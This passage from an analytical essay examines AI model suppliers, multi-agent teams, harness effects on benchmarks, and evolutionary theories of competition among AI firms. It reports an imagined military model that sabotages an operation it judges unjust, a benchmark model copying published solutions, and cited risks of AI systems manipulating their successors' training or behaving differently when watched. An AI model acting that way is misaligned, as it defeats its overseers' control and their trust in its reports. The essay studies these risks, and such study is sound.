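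Cursor could still lose a larger share of its customers than the share of its traffic that goes to OpenAI's models. If one customer in twenty used those models for everything and the rest never did, a cutoff could drive away at most 5% of customers. But the same 5% of traffic could come from half the customers using the models for one request in ten, perhaps the hardest one. If a fifth of that half left, Cursor would lose 10% of its customers.

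*OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. The market analysts IDC (2026) thought that OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor would turn access to models into a means of competing with rivals. They thought it would strengthen OpenAI's own Codex by removing a leading alternative, and give SpaceX more reason to build Cursor's harness around Grok. Customers would then increasingly have to choose a model and its harness together.

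The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that kept OpenAI's models in Grok Build and added GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

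Nobody outside the companies knows why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays three guesses from TechCrunch: OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, SpaceX may have wanted to protect its $60 billion purchase, and SpaceX may hope to sell data centre space to OpenAI. The first would mean that a popular product has some power over its suppliers, while the last has little to do with the product.

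The reversal also prevented a useful natural experiment. If OpenAI's models had disappeared from Cursor while the editor, its price and its owner stayed the same, customer cancellations over the following weeks would have come close to a swap test.

A product maker can reduce its dependence on suppliers by training its own model, but that model is also derived from earlier ones. Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot cannot recall, but Cursor still came under pressure from the United States Congress, where two House committees investigated the use of Chinese models. Cursor told them that it would look into gradually phasing out open models developed in China, UA.News reports. Grok 4.5 comes from Cursor's own parent company, so an outside supplier can no longer withdraw it in a dispute. But the December agreement probably restricts how SpaceX can use OpenAI's outputs in training,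 so SpaceX may have no right to train the next Grok on GPT-6 Astra's answers, even though Grok Build can offer that model to customers.

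## Whether customers select the team of agents or its component models

Some products use several models to answer one request, which makes it harder to tell what the customer is choosing. An agent called an orchestrator divides the task and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents. Each agent can run on a different checkpoint, but the customer gets a single answer. Such a team can gain customers even as one of its models is removed.

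### How a team answers one request

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a team, the Research feature in Claude. A lead agent first plans the search. It saves the plan outside its context, the text a model can take into account at once, because anything beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each an objective, an output format and limits on its task. In one of Anthropic's test questions, which was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, each subagent could take a different group of companies.

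Each subagent searches in its own context and returns only its findings, so the lead agent doesn't have to read the unhelpful pages. The lead agent combines the findings and starts more subagents if there are gaps. A separate citation agent then matches the claims to their sources, and the user receives one report. A single agent, searching step by step, failed to answer the question.

The user also gets one bill, which does not show what each agent contributed. When users complained that the system was "not finding obvious information", even Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor source or a failed tool. Once they began tracing what the agents did, they could fix the part responsible.

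Engineers can therefore select among parts that customers never see. Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, or gave instructions so vague that several subagents ran the same searches. The engineers fixed this mainly by rewriting prompts. They also built an agent that tested faulty tools and rewrote their descriptions, which cut later agents' task completion time by 40%. Customers could reward only the combined effect of these changes, by continuing to use the product.

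Some products show customers more of the team's parts. Claude Code lets users define their own subagents, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train teams of agents. Those users can judge and replace a single subagent. In other systems, the orchestrator does some of the selecting. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a team whose orchestrator creates subagents during the task and assigns each one its role, model, tools and context. Like a router, such an orchestrator can move work from one checkpoint to another without a customer asking.

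### Which weights the developers trained

Published teams differ in whether their developers trained the orchestrator, the subagents or neither:

| Team | Orchestrator | Subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's Research feature, as tested in 2025 | Claude Opus 4, with no reported training for the role | Claude Sonnet 4, likewise |
| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm | Weights updated | Weights frozen |
| WideSeek-R1 and M-GRPO | Weights updated | Weights updated |
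| MATPO | Weights updated | The same weights as the orchestrator |

Anthropic's team of agents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test. This is presumably a relative gain, since a gain of 90 percentage points would mean the single agent almost always failed. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents use about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, although Anthropic argues for teams partly because a single agent runs out of context before it can use that many.

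According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, while the subagents ran on fixed earlier checkpoints. The final answer does not show which subagents did their part well, so training every agent on that result would reward some bad work and penalize some good work. Moonshot also wanted to avoid the instability of training all the agents at once.

The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

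r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task. Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for starting subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. But an orchestrator can collect that reward by starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The weights on these two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, fell to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator's reward depended only on the finished result, much as a customer's satisfaction does.

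The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, against 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. On WideSearch, which tests gathering many facts, it scored 79.0% against 72.7%, and on Moonshot's own swarm test it scored 58.3% against 41.6%. However, a single agent that discarded old context when it ran out of room scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so 14.3 points of the swarm's 17.8-point gain there did not require a team. The swarm's speed may matter more to customers, since it reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

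Kimi offered the swarm as a research preview with up to 100 subagents. The subagents also ran on K2.5, so customers who chose this team chose its model too. The two are separate choices only when a team can use another developer's model in one of its roles.

Two research systems, WideSeek-R1 and M-GRPO, train the orchestrator and subagent roles together. MATPO uses one set of weights for both roles, so what the model learns as a subagent also changes it as an orchestrator. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed how they train the models in Claude Code and Codex with reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how far those models have adapted to working in teams.

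Records of a working product may not show what each part contributes either. Suppose an orchestrator handles easy tasks alone and succeeds on 90% of them, but starts subagents for hard tasks and succeeds on 60%. The records would make subagents look harmful, even if the orchestrator would have managed only 30% of the hard tasks alone. According to the same survey, to know what a subagent added, engineers need results with and without it from the same starting point, or strong assumptions.

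### Replacing one model in a team

A hypothetical team of agents succeeds on 80% of its tasks. Its success rate falls to 78% with a cheaper subagent model, but to 60% with a cheaper orchestrator model. *SwarmResearch* (2026) reports an asymmetry of this kind. In one experiment, MiniMax-M2.5 served as the subagent model but struggled as the orchestrator, even though its only job in that role was to choose which earlier solution to develop further. The researchers gave the orchestrator role to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

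A customer who gave the invented team 50 tasks would see about 40 successes with the original subagents and 39 with the cheaper ones. It would take about 6,500 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the effect of the cheaper orchestrator would take about 80 tasks with each version. The engineers of a popular product can collect 6,500 results, but most customers can't. Customers could therefore punish a bad choice of orchestrator, but they would probably never notice the change of subagents.

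The engineers have good reason to switch to cheaper subagents. Suppose the orchestrator's tokens cost $0.20 per task and the subagents' $0.80, and each cheaper model costs a fifth as much as the one it replaces. The original team costs $1.00 per task, or $1.25 per success. With cheaper subagents, the cost per success falls to $0.46. With a cheaper orchestrator instead, it rises to $1.40, because the team fails more often and still uses the expensive subagents. After the engineers switch subagents, the product keeps its customers, but the old subagent model loses the four fifths of the product's model spending that used to go to it.

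The 20 points for the orchestrator and 2 for the subagents are the losses from replacing one part while the other stays strong, so they can't be treated as shares of the team's score. If neither part could complete a task without the other, removing either would lose all 80 points, and the two contributions measured this way would add up to 160.

To know how the parts depend on each other, the engineers also have to test a team with both cheaper models. If the two losses simply added up, it would succeed on 58% of tasks. But perhaps the strong orchestrator catches most of the subagents' mistakes, and strong subagents can make sense of poor instructions. A team with neither safeguard might then manage only 40%:

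| Success rate | Strong subagents | Cheaper subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong orchestrator | 80% | 78% |
| Cheaper orchestrator | 60% | 40% |

In this team, better subagents add 2 points alongside the strong orchestrator and 20 alongside the cheaper one. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages each upgrade's contribution over every order in which the upgrades could be made. Starting from the cheapest team, upgrading the orchestrator first adds 38 points, and then upgrading the subagents adds 2. In the other order, each upgrade adds 20. The averages are 29 points for the orchestrator and 11 for the subagents, which sum to the full 40-point gain.

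That is a fair way to divide credit, but a poor guide to buying a model. An engineer who pays for better subagents will gain either 2 points or 20, depending on the orchestrator already in place, rather than the average of 11. Engineers could therefore choose a subagent checkpoint for one team and reject the same checkpoint for another.

### Model against harness

Few published experiments vary the models inside a team one at a time. Many more vary the model and its harness, usually with a single agent, and so test how much the results depend on the software around a model.

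ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These were each harness's best scores and came from different reasoning settings, but the gap was still 36 points when both used the maximum setting. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

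The harness also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. Across the six settings, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. As in the invented team, the effects of the harness and the reasoning setting are not additive, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for differences.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra support it. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% on ARC Prize's test. If that claim holds on comparable games,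 two models 32 points apart with the Standard harness would score almost the same with harnesses that suit them.

Coding gives a very different picture. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open models in three scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, with no such limit. The percentages of tasks solved were:

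| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling's failure rate nearly doubled, from 8.4% with OpenCode to 15.9% with Pi.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a formula for separating such effects:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

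Here y is the score in one run and μ is the average of all scores. The model's effect is α, the harness's effect is β, and γ is what a particular combination of the two adds or takes away. The remainder, ε, is variation between repeated runs. If γ is large, there is no general answer to whether the model or the harness is better.

In a similar analysis, Dan and colleagues attribute 2.65% of the variance in their results to the model, 0.29% to the scaffold and 0.36% to the combination of the two. Almost all the rest comes from differences between tasks and chance differences between runs. If those differences are excluded, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variance, the scaffold for 9% and the combination for 11%. Much of the small scaffold effect came from Inkling.

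The scaffold had a much larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. A buyer paying by the token might give up 1.5 points of accuracy to halve the bill, but a ranking by accuracy wouldn't show that option.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested more models on a wider range of work. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in its own developer's harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effects of the models spanned 0.451 and those of the harnesses 0.087, about a fifth as much. However, the models ranged from GPT-5 nano, which is small and cheap, to Claude Opus 4.6. Two leading models differ much less, so for a buyer choosing between them, the harness could matter as much as the model.

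Other comparisons found large scaffold effects in coding too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. It also cites a leaderboard on which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to nearly 48 points. Some of these gaps may reflect faults in the tests. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro, they had to repair or remove 66% of its tasks. They also found that a model with open internet access had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. A scaffold can score higher only because it makes such copying easier.

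Small samples can also exaggerate differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found that the same model's score differed by up to 27 percentage points between scaffolds. That is a difference of only four tasks, and repeating one combination unchanged moved its score by two tasks. One scaffold did come last with all three models, which would happen about one time in sixteen if the rankings were random.

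The results conflict less than they seem to. A harness matters most when it does not give the model something it needs, such as its own earlier reasoning, and matters little when all the available harnesses are adequate. A customer choosing among mature coding tools is probably choosing among mostly adequate harnesses, while a company building its first agent may be leaving out something the model needs without knowing it.

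### Model names and finished work

Model names probably influence what people try. After Astra's release, a comparison of its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without that caveat. Readers who acted on it would have credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. Some products also list models by name in a menu, and in 2025 subscribers demanded the return of GPT-4o specifically.

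A name on a menu doesn't help customers much in choosing a team, because it usually refers to one model and doesn't identify the prompts, the division of work or the other agents. Customers can judge the finished work more easily. Someone who asks for a list of board members can check whether it is complete, how long it took and what it cost, and Anthropic's users complained about missing information. This suggests to me that names matter most for the first purchase and results matter more for renewal, at least where customers can tell good results from bad ones.

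None of these benchmarks measured purchases, so they cannot confirm that view. Dan and colleagues write that practitioners use SWE-Bench Pro scores to choose models and scaffolds, but offer no data on what anyone bought. A high score may lead to sales, or a company may buy whichever product its existing supplier offers. A scaffold that raises accuracy by ten points also might not raise retention, if customers mostly give the product tasks it could already do.

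The maker of a team could test both explanations with a swap test that also varies what customers know. Suppose the team's orchestrator runs on a famous model. The maker could show the model's name to a random half of new customers and, independently, give a random half of all new customers a version of the team that does measurably better work. If the name attracted more subscribers but didn't affect renewals, while the better work raised renewals whether or not customers saw the name, customers would be staying for the team's results. If renewals depended on the name instead, customers would be loyal to the model's developer, and the team's maker could lose them by changing models.

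## How competition selects among AI firms

Two laboratories that rent the same chips and hire from the same universities can still produce different models, because they gather data, test candidate models and decide on releases differently. The one that gains customers can afford to use its methods on a larger scale. This works as selection to the extent that the methods persist inside the firm and cause its growth.

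### Routines, search and profit

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed a theory of this kind in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms follow routines, which are established ways of doing things such as setting prices or choosing research projects, rather than working out the best possible course of action. A firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory. When profits disappoint, it searches for alternatives by trying variations on what it already does or imitating a competitor. Profitable firms invest and grow, which spreads their routines over more of the industry, while unprofitable firms shrink. An industry can therefore change because its firms grow at different rates (the first term of the Price equation) or because they alter their own routines (the second term).

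An AI laboratory has routines for handling data, which determine, for example, whether users' clicks feed into training. It also has evaluation gates, which are tests that a candidate model must pass, and release rules, which specify who can overrule a bad result. OpenAI had a routine of trusting A/B tests over its expert testers, and changed it after the GPT-4o episode.

Some firms write their routines down, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. The policy originally required tests of new models every three months. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), staff finished one round three days late, and the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. This was search in Nelson and Winter's sense, although the disappointing result was a missed deadline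 rather than a loss of profit.

Routines also spread between firms. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. California and New York have since begun to require such frameworks by law. Anthropic credits its own example, but its rivals may have responded independently to the same worries. If so, the resemblance would not count as copying under Godfrey-Smith's definition.

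### The firm as an interactor

Hodgson and Knudsen treat a routine as a disposition, not as behaviour, since a firm's routines still exist on a Sunday when nobody is at work. A routine depends on a group of people whose habits prompt one another, so it usually dies with the firm even if every employee finds another job. This shared fate is central to their case that the firm is an interactor. They write p(i, j) for the probability that i perishes if j does, and ε for a small number. A firm w with a set of routines must meet four conditions:

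- For every routine r, p(r, w) is at least 1 − ε, so the routines almost certainly perish with the firm.
- Each routine is part of the firm and deals with the outside world through it.
- For any replicator or interactor x outside that set, p(x, w) and p(w, x) are both below ε, so neither depends on the other for survival.
- The firm's properties affect how many successors its routines have.

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that firms generally meet these conditions but teams inside firms do not, because a team usually dissolves when its firm fails. Takeovers complicate this argument because an acquired team can survive inside the buyer. They reply that a takeover is not the death of a firm, and that acquired routines seldom survive intact.

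A model's weights fit this account badly. If a laboratory went bankrupt, a buyer could run its weights file on other servers the next day, so the weights can outlast the firm. By the first condition, they are therefore not a component of the firm in the way its routines are. The same objection applies to routines that a laboratory turns into code, such as an automated set of tests. A bankrupt laboratory would lose the less tangible part of its routines, such as the experience that lets staff recognise when a good test score is misleading.

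The third condition also excludes some AI companies. An app maker that could not survive the loss of its only model supplier would fail if the supplier did, and that failure might be weak evidence about the app maker's own routines.

### Market shares in the replicator equation

Economists often describe the growth and decline of firms with the replicator equation, which biologists also use for competing types in a population. In yearly steps it is

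x′ = x (1 + g) / (1 + ḡ),

where x is a firm's market share, g its growth rate, ḡ the average growth rate weighted by market share, and x′ the firm's share a year later. Here is one step for an invented market with a total size of 100:

| Firm | Share | Growth | Size after a year | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 60 | 47% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 45 | 35% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 22 | 17% |

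The market grows to 127, so the average growth rate, ḡ, is 27%. Firm A grows by 20% but loses share because it grows more slowly than the average. If each firm's growth rate stayed the same, B would overtake A in the third year.

The equation leaves out mergers and new entrants. A firm with no share can never gain any, and a firm whose sales shrink but don't stop never disappears. The growth rates are inputs, so the equation cannot show whether B grew because of a better model, a better product or generous investors. It also omits changes inside the firms. If B abandoned careful testing during the year, its growth would no longer spread careful testing. The answer also depends on whether x measures users, tokens or revenue.

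### Inertia and crowding

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave less weight to change within firms than Nelson and Winter did. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that customers and investors favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Reliability requires stable procedures, which are hard to change. An organisation that rebuilds its core activities temporarily raises its risk of failure, even if the new design is better. On this view, an industry changes mainly because old kinds of firm fail and people start new kinds.

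Hannan and Freeman's approach, organizational ecology, therefore studies founding and failure rates. Its best-known result is density dependence. When an industry has few firms, each new one makes the business look more legitimate to investors, customers and recruits, so foundings rise and failures fall. Once there are many, additional firms mostly intensify competition, and both trends reverse. A common formula for the founding rate is

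k × exp(aN − bN²),

where N is the number of firms and k, a and b are positive constants. With a = 0.04 and b = 0.0004, the rate peaks at 50 firms, at 2.7 times its initial level, and returns to that level at 100.

The evidence on AI firms is not yet enough to test this pattern. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* maps who did what in the industry around 2020, using a large survey and 37 interviews with executives. A few technology companies controlled most of the supply. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent were active at nearly every stage, from computing infrastructure to finished applications. Deployed systems also produced data for improving them, which gave large firms a further advantage. Because the paper describes the industry at one point in time, it contains no founding or failure rates.

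Later events partly fit that picture. OpenAI and Anthropic both became leading developers, although neither is among the five integrated companies and Anthropic was founded only in 2021, by people who had left OpenAI. The five companies' dominance in 2020 therefore did not keep newcomers out, but it did leave them dependent, because both rent much of their computing from some of the five.

To test density dependence, researchers would need yearly counts of AI developers and the dates when each one started and closed. They would also have to decide which firms form one population, because a combined count would hide opposite effects on different kinds of firms. If a company that trains large models succeeds, it could encourage hundreds of people to found companies that build on those models, while discouraging anyone from training a rival.

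Concentration figures are no substitute for tracking each firm's market share. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the market shares. In the invented market, it barely changes over the year, from 0.380 to 0.379, even though firm B gains five percentage points.

The evidence on inertia in AI firms is mixed. By the time Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, the company had issued nine versions in under three years. But most of the revisions were minor, and a company can rewrite a document much faster than it can change its staff's habits.

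### When machines favour their own production

Selection among firms can also interact with selection among the machines they use. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software determines how its output is divided between the two. Software with the setting h first makes h copies of the machine, each with the same software, and then uses the remaining output for consumer goods. The supply of electricity is fixed.

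Suppose a machine given e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output and then wears out. Consumers do best when each unit of electricity runs one machine, so the efficient setting is h = 1. Each machine then produces two units, one to replace itself and one for people to consume. In a competitive market, a unit of electricity costs as much as a unit of goods, and firms break even.

Suppose a copying error creates a machine with h = 1.5. If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay anything for such machines. The machine's owner would then pay for one unit of electricity and get half a unit of goods and some worthless copies, losing half a unit. The owner therefore cuts the power, and the line dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient outcome can be stable in this way, but transparency does not guarantee it. If buyers could read the software but paid the same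 for every machine, owners would have no reason to cut the power, and the overproducing machines would spread.

If nobody can read the software, all machines must sell at the same price, so the owner of the faulty machine loses nothing and keeps it running. Its descendants multiply by 1.5 each generation while normal machines only replace themselves, so after ten generations the descendants are about 58 times as numerous. In the only stable outcome, three machines share each unit of electricity. Each produces exactly one unit of output, which is just enough to replace itself, so people get nothing.

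Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these two. Buyers see a signal of how many copies a machine made, with a random error between −a and a. Any signal above 1 + a reveals a machine that overproduces. Suppose that buyers destroy all copies from a machine with such a signal. A machine with setting h then leaves on average

h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(y) is the probability that the error is at most y. If this exceeds 1, the machine spreads.

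Suppose a = 0.1 and the likelihood of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at the limits. A machine that makes 5% too many copies is caught one time in eight and leaves 0.92 surviving copies on average, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many is caught once in 200 times and leaves 1.005, so its line doubles about every 140 generations. Halving the excess halves the machine's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough excess always raises the average number of surviving copies above one. Ely and Szentes prove that with any such imperfection, however slight, only the outcome without consumption is stable.

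Competition can restrain the machines only through prices, and prices can respond only to differences that buyers can detect. Each firm in the model always maximises its profit, even in the case where the economy feeds nobody.

The proof depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the error has a continuous probability density, which makes errors near the limit very rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1% too many copies would be caught one time in 20 and leave an average of only 0.96 surviving copies. Buyers could then contain it by destroying suspect machines.

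Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single signal, but copies of a weights file are identical, so someone who knew which machines shared a version could average their results. With the triangular error above, averaging about 130 machines would give an 80% chance of detecting the 1% excess at the usual significance level. Averaging works only if version labels are accurate, and Li and colleagues noted that hosts can alter a model without changing its name. It would not work at all if the machines behaved differently when watched.

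The theorem also identifies which outcomes resist invasion, but not how quickly an economy would move between them. If the advantage were half a percent per generation, people might have a long time to notice the shift.

Today's closest counterpart to these machines is a model that helps build its successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the risk that AI systems widely used inside AI companies could manipulate how later systems are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. A laboratory that could not detect a slight bias of this kind would be in the same position as Ely and Szentes's buyers.

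### Selection inside and between firms

Ely and Szentes's firms differ only in their machines, so a well-run firm cannot gain on a badly run one. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, makes room for such differences. He uses a form of the Price equation that separates selection between firms from selection inside them:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

As before, z is a trait and w is the number of successors. W and Z are each firm's averages of w and z. The first term is positive when firms with more of the trait grow faster. The second term is the average effect of selection among the people and AI agents within each firm. This version assumes that copies match their originals.

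The two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose two firms each run 100 AI agents, of which 80 are careful in firm A and 20 in firm B. Inside both firms, managers copy careless agents 20% more often because they finish sooner, but customers prefer A. In A each careful agent leaves 1.5 successors and each careless one 1.8, while in B the figures are 0.75 and 0.9:

| | Careful agents before | Careful agents after |
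|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 156 (77%) |
| Firm B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 15 of 87 (17%) |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | 135 of 243 (56%) |

Carefulness becomes more common overall even though it declines within each firm, because selection between firms adds 8.5 percentage points and selection within them subtracts 3. If customers stopped noticing the difference between the firms and the firms grew equally fast, carefulness would decline overall.

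Harré then divides the second term into selection among people, selection among AI agents, and cross-terms linking the success of one with the performance of the other. For example, a manager promoted because her agent works well would contribute to a cross-term. The parts add up exactly if each unit is one person paired with one agent and their contributions are additive, but it is harder to fit in a person who supervises fifty agents.

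He also draws on the economist Masahiko Aoki, who described a firm as a set of linked games that together process information, and on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, such as penalties that grow with repeated offences. Such rules change which behaviour is rewarded inside a firm. If A and B penalised careless work enough that managers copied careful agents more often, both terms in the example would be positive.

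Harré points out that an equation built from covariances does not identify causes. Finding out why firm A grew would still take a swap test or something like it.

### A pause that depends on rivals

Competition is thought to limit what a firm can do for safety. In the invented market, for example, if firm B paused a release for safety reasons and grew by 10% instead of 50%, it would end the year with 29% of the market instead of 35%. But if all three firms slowed to 10% growth, their shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%.

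Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally took no account of competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, which said its safety levels would require the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made that commitment conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

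Press accounts often reduce the new condition to a lead over competitors, but there are two ways in which a duty to delay can arise. Both apply to "highly capable" models, a category for systems that could greatly speed up AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
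| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Competitors are close, and some have weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Competition is fiercest in the situation in the last row. Anthropic remains free to pause there, as it made explicit in version 3.1, but has not promised to. The company itself judges which situation applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

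Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It gives other reasons in its announcement: tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed its danger thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet some of the planned security requirements by itself.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more personal defence of the change, an insider who had pushed for it writes that the policy had always allowed revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. One commenter on the post calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argues that the old text plainly read as unconditional. Both can be right, because a promise that its maker may rewrite differs from one that lapses automatically when a rival catches up.

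It is less clear whether this counts as selection by the market. Anthropic abandoned the rule before it had paused or lost customers because of it, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Hodgson and Knudsen call this kind of choice vicarious selection, in which managers drop a routine because they expect it to fail. Their expectation may be wrong, but it is never tested in the market because they have already dropped the routine.

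Some evidence also suggests that safety rules can survive competition. Anthropic reports that it introduced the safeguards of its third safety level on its own and at reasonable cost. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released a successor seven weeks later. Neither case involved a long pause while a rival pulled ahead, so these cases suggest that safety rules can survive when they place a moderate burden on a firm, but they don't show how large a burden would be too much.

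### What competition leaves open

In *The importance of AI character*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider whether competition will erase the effect of developers' choices about how AI systems behave. They define character as stable dispositions, such as honesty or obedience, whether these come from the weights, the surrounding software or several AI systems acting as one. The case that competition will erase this effect is that customers, governments and armies will reward certain characters, and that users who dislike a model's character will instruct or retrain it to behave differently.

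They accept that these pressures narrow firms' choices, but doubt that they determine every choice. Companies with quite different cultures succeed today, and in a market with a handful of leading firms, small differences may not put a firm at a disadvantage before AI has changed the market itself. The replicator equation supports this doubt. If two equally large firms are identical except that a safety rule lowers one firm's growth from 30% to 29% a year, that firm would take about 90 years to fall to half the other's size. But managers who believe the rule slows growth could abolish it in an afternoon, so a firm's beliefs about competition may matter more than competition itself.

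MacAskill and Davidson also point to behaviour in rare situations. A constitutional crisis may never occur during a model's commercial life, so customers cannot reward or punish what the model would do in one. Developers are therefore free to make their models refuse to help with a coup, but also free to neglect the matter.

Developers' early choices may also shape the expectations of the customers who later select among them. People used to AI systems with ethical commitments may be appalled by one without them, while people used to systems that follow any legal instruction may see a refusal as a defect. Either expectation could sustain itself, since companies would build what their customers expected.

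On their account, a company far ahead of all the others has the most freedom and might face none of the usual pressures. Anthropic's policy also requires the most caution in that position. But a firm must first get that far ahead, and firms that did not delay tend to win a race in which delay sets a firm back.

Large buyers can leave AI firms much less room to decide how their models behave. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, the armed forces adopt a laboratory's model, which was trained to have exemplary character. The model concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president denounces the laboratory, and the military switches to a competitor's model that follows instructions. In an alternative version, the first model works under public rules, written with bipartisan support, on when it will help. It assists with the operation, and the military keeps using it.

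## Spinoffs, acqui-hires and departures as reproduction among AI laboratories

A laboratory can spread its routines by losing staff as well as by growing. Researchers who leave to found a company take with them a way of building and testing models, while their old employer continues to operate. This resembles biological reproduction more closely than a change in market share does.

A new firm counts as the offspring of an older one only if it has identifiable parents, usually its founders' former employers, and got some of its know-how from them. It should also resemble its parents more than it resembles unrelated firms founded at the same time. Nearly every new AI laboratory trains neural networks on rented chips, so two laboratories that share this practice need not be related.

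In Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, this kind of heredity becomes a condition on probabilities. If a proportion s of firms in an industry have some trait, then

P(trait, if the parent had it) > s > P(trait, if the parent lacked it),

where the parent's trait is the one it had when the founders left. Suppose half of all new laboratories test for sycophancy before release. Heredity would require a higher proportion among those whose founders came from laboratories with such tests, and a lower one among the rest.

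### Carmakers, chipmakers and law firms

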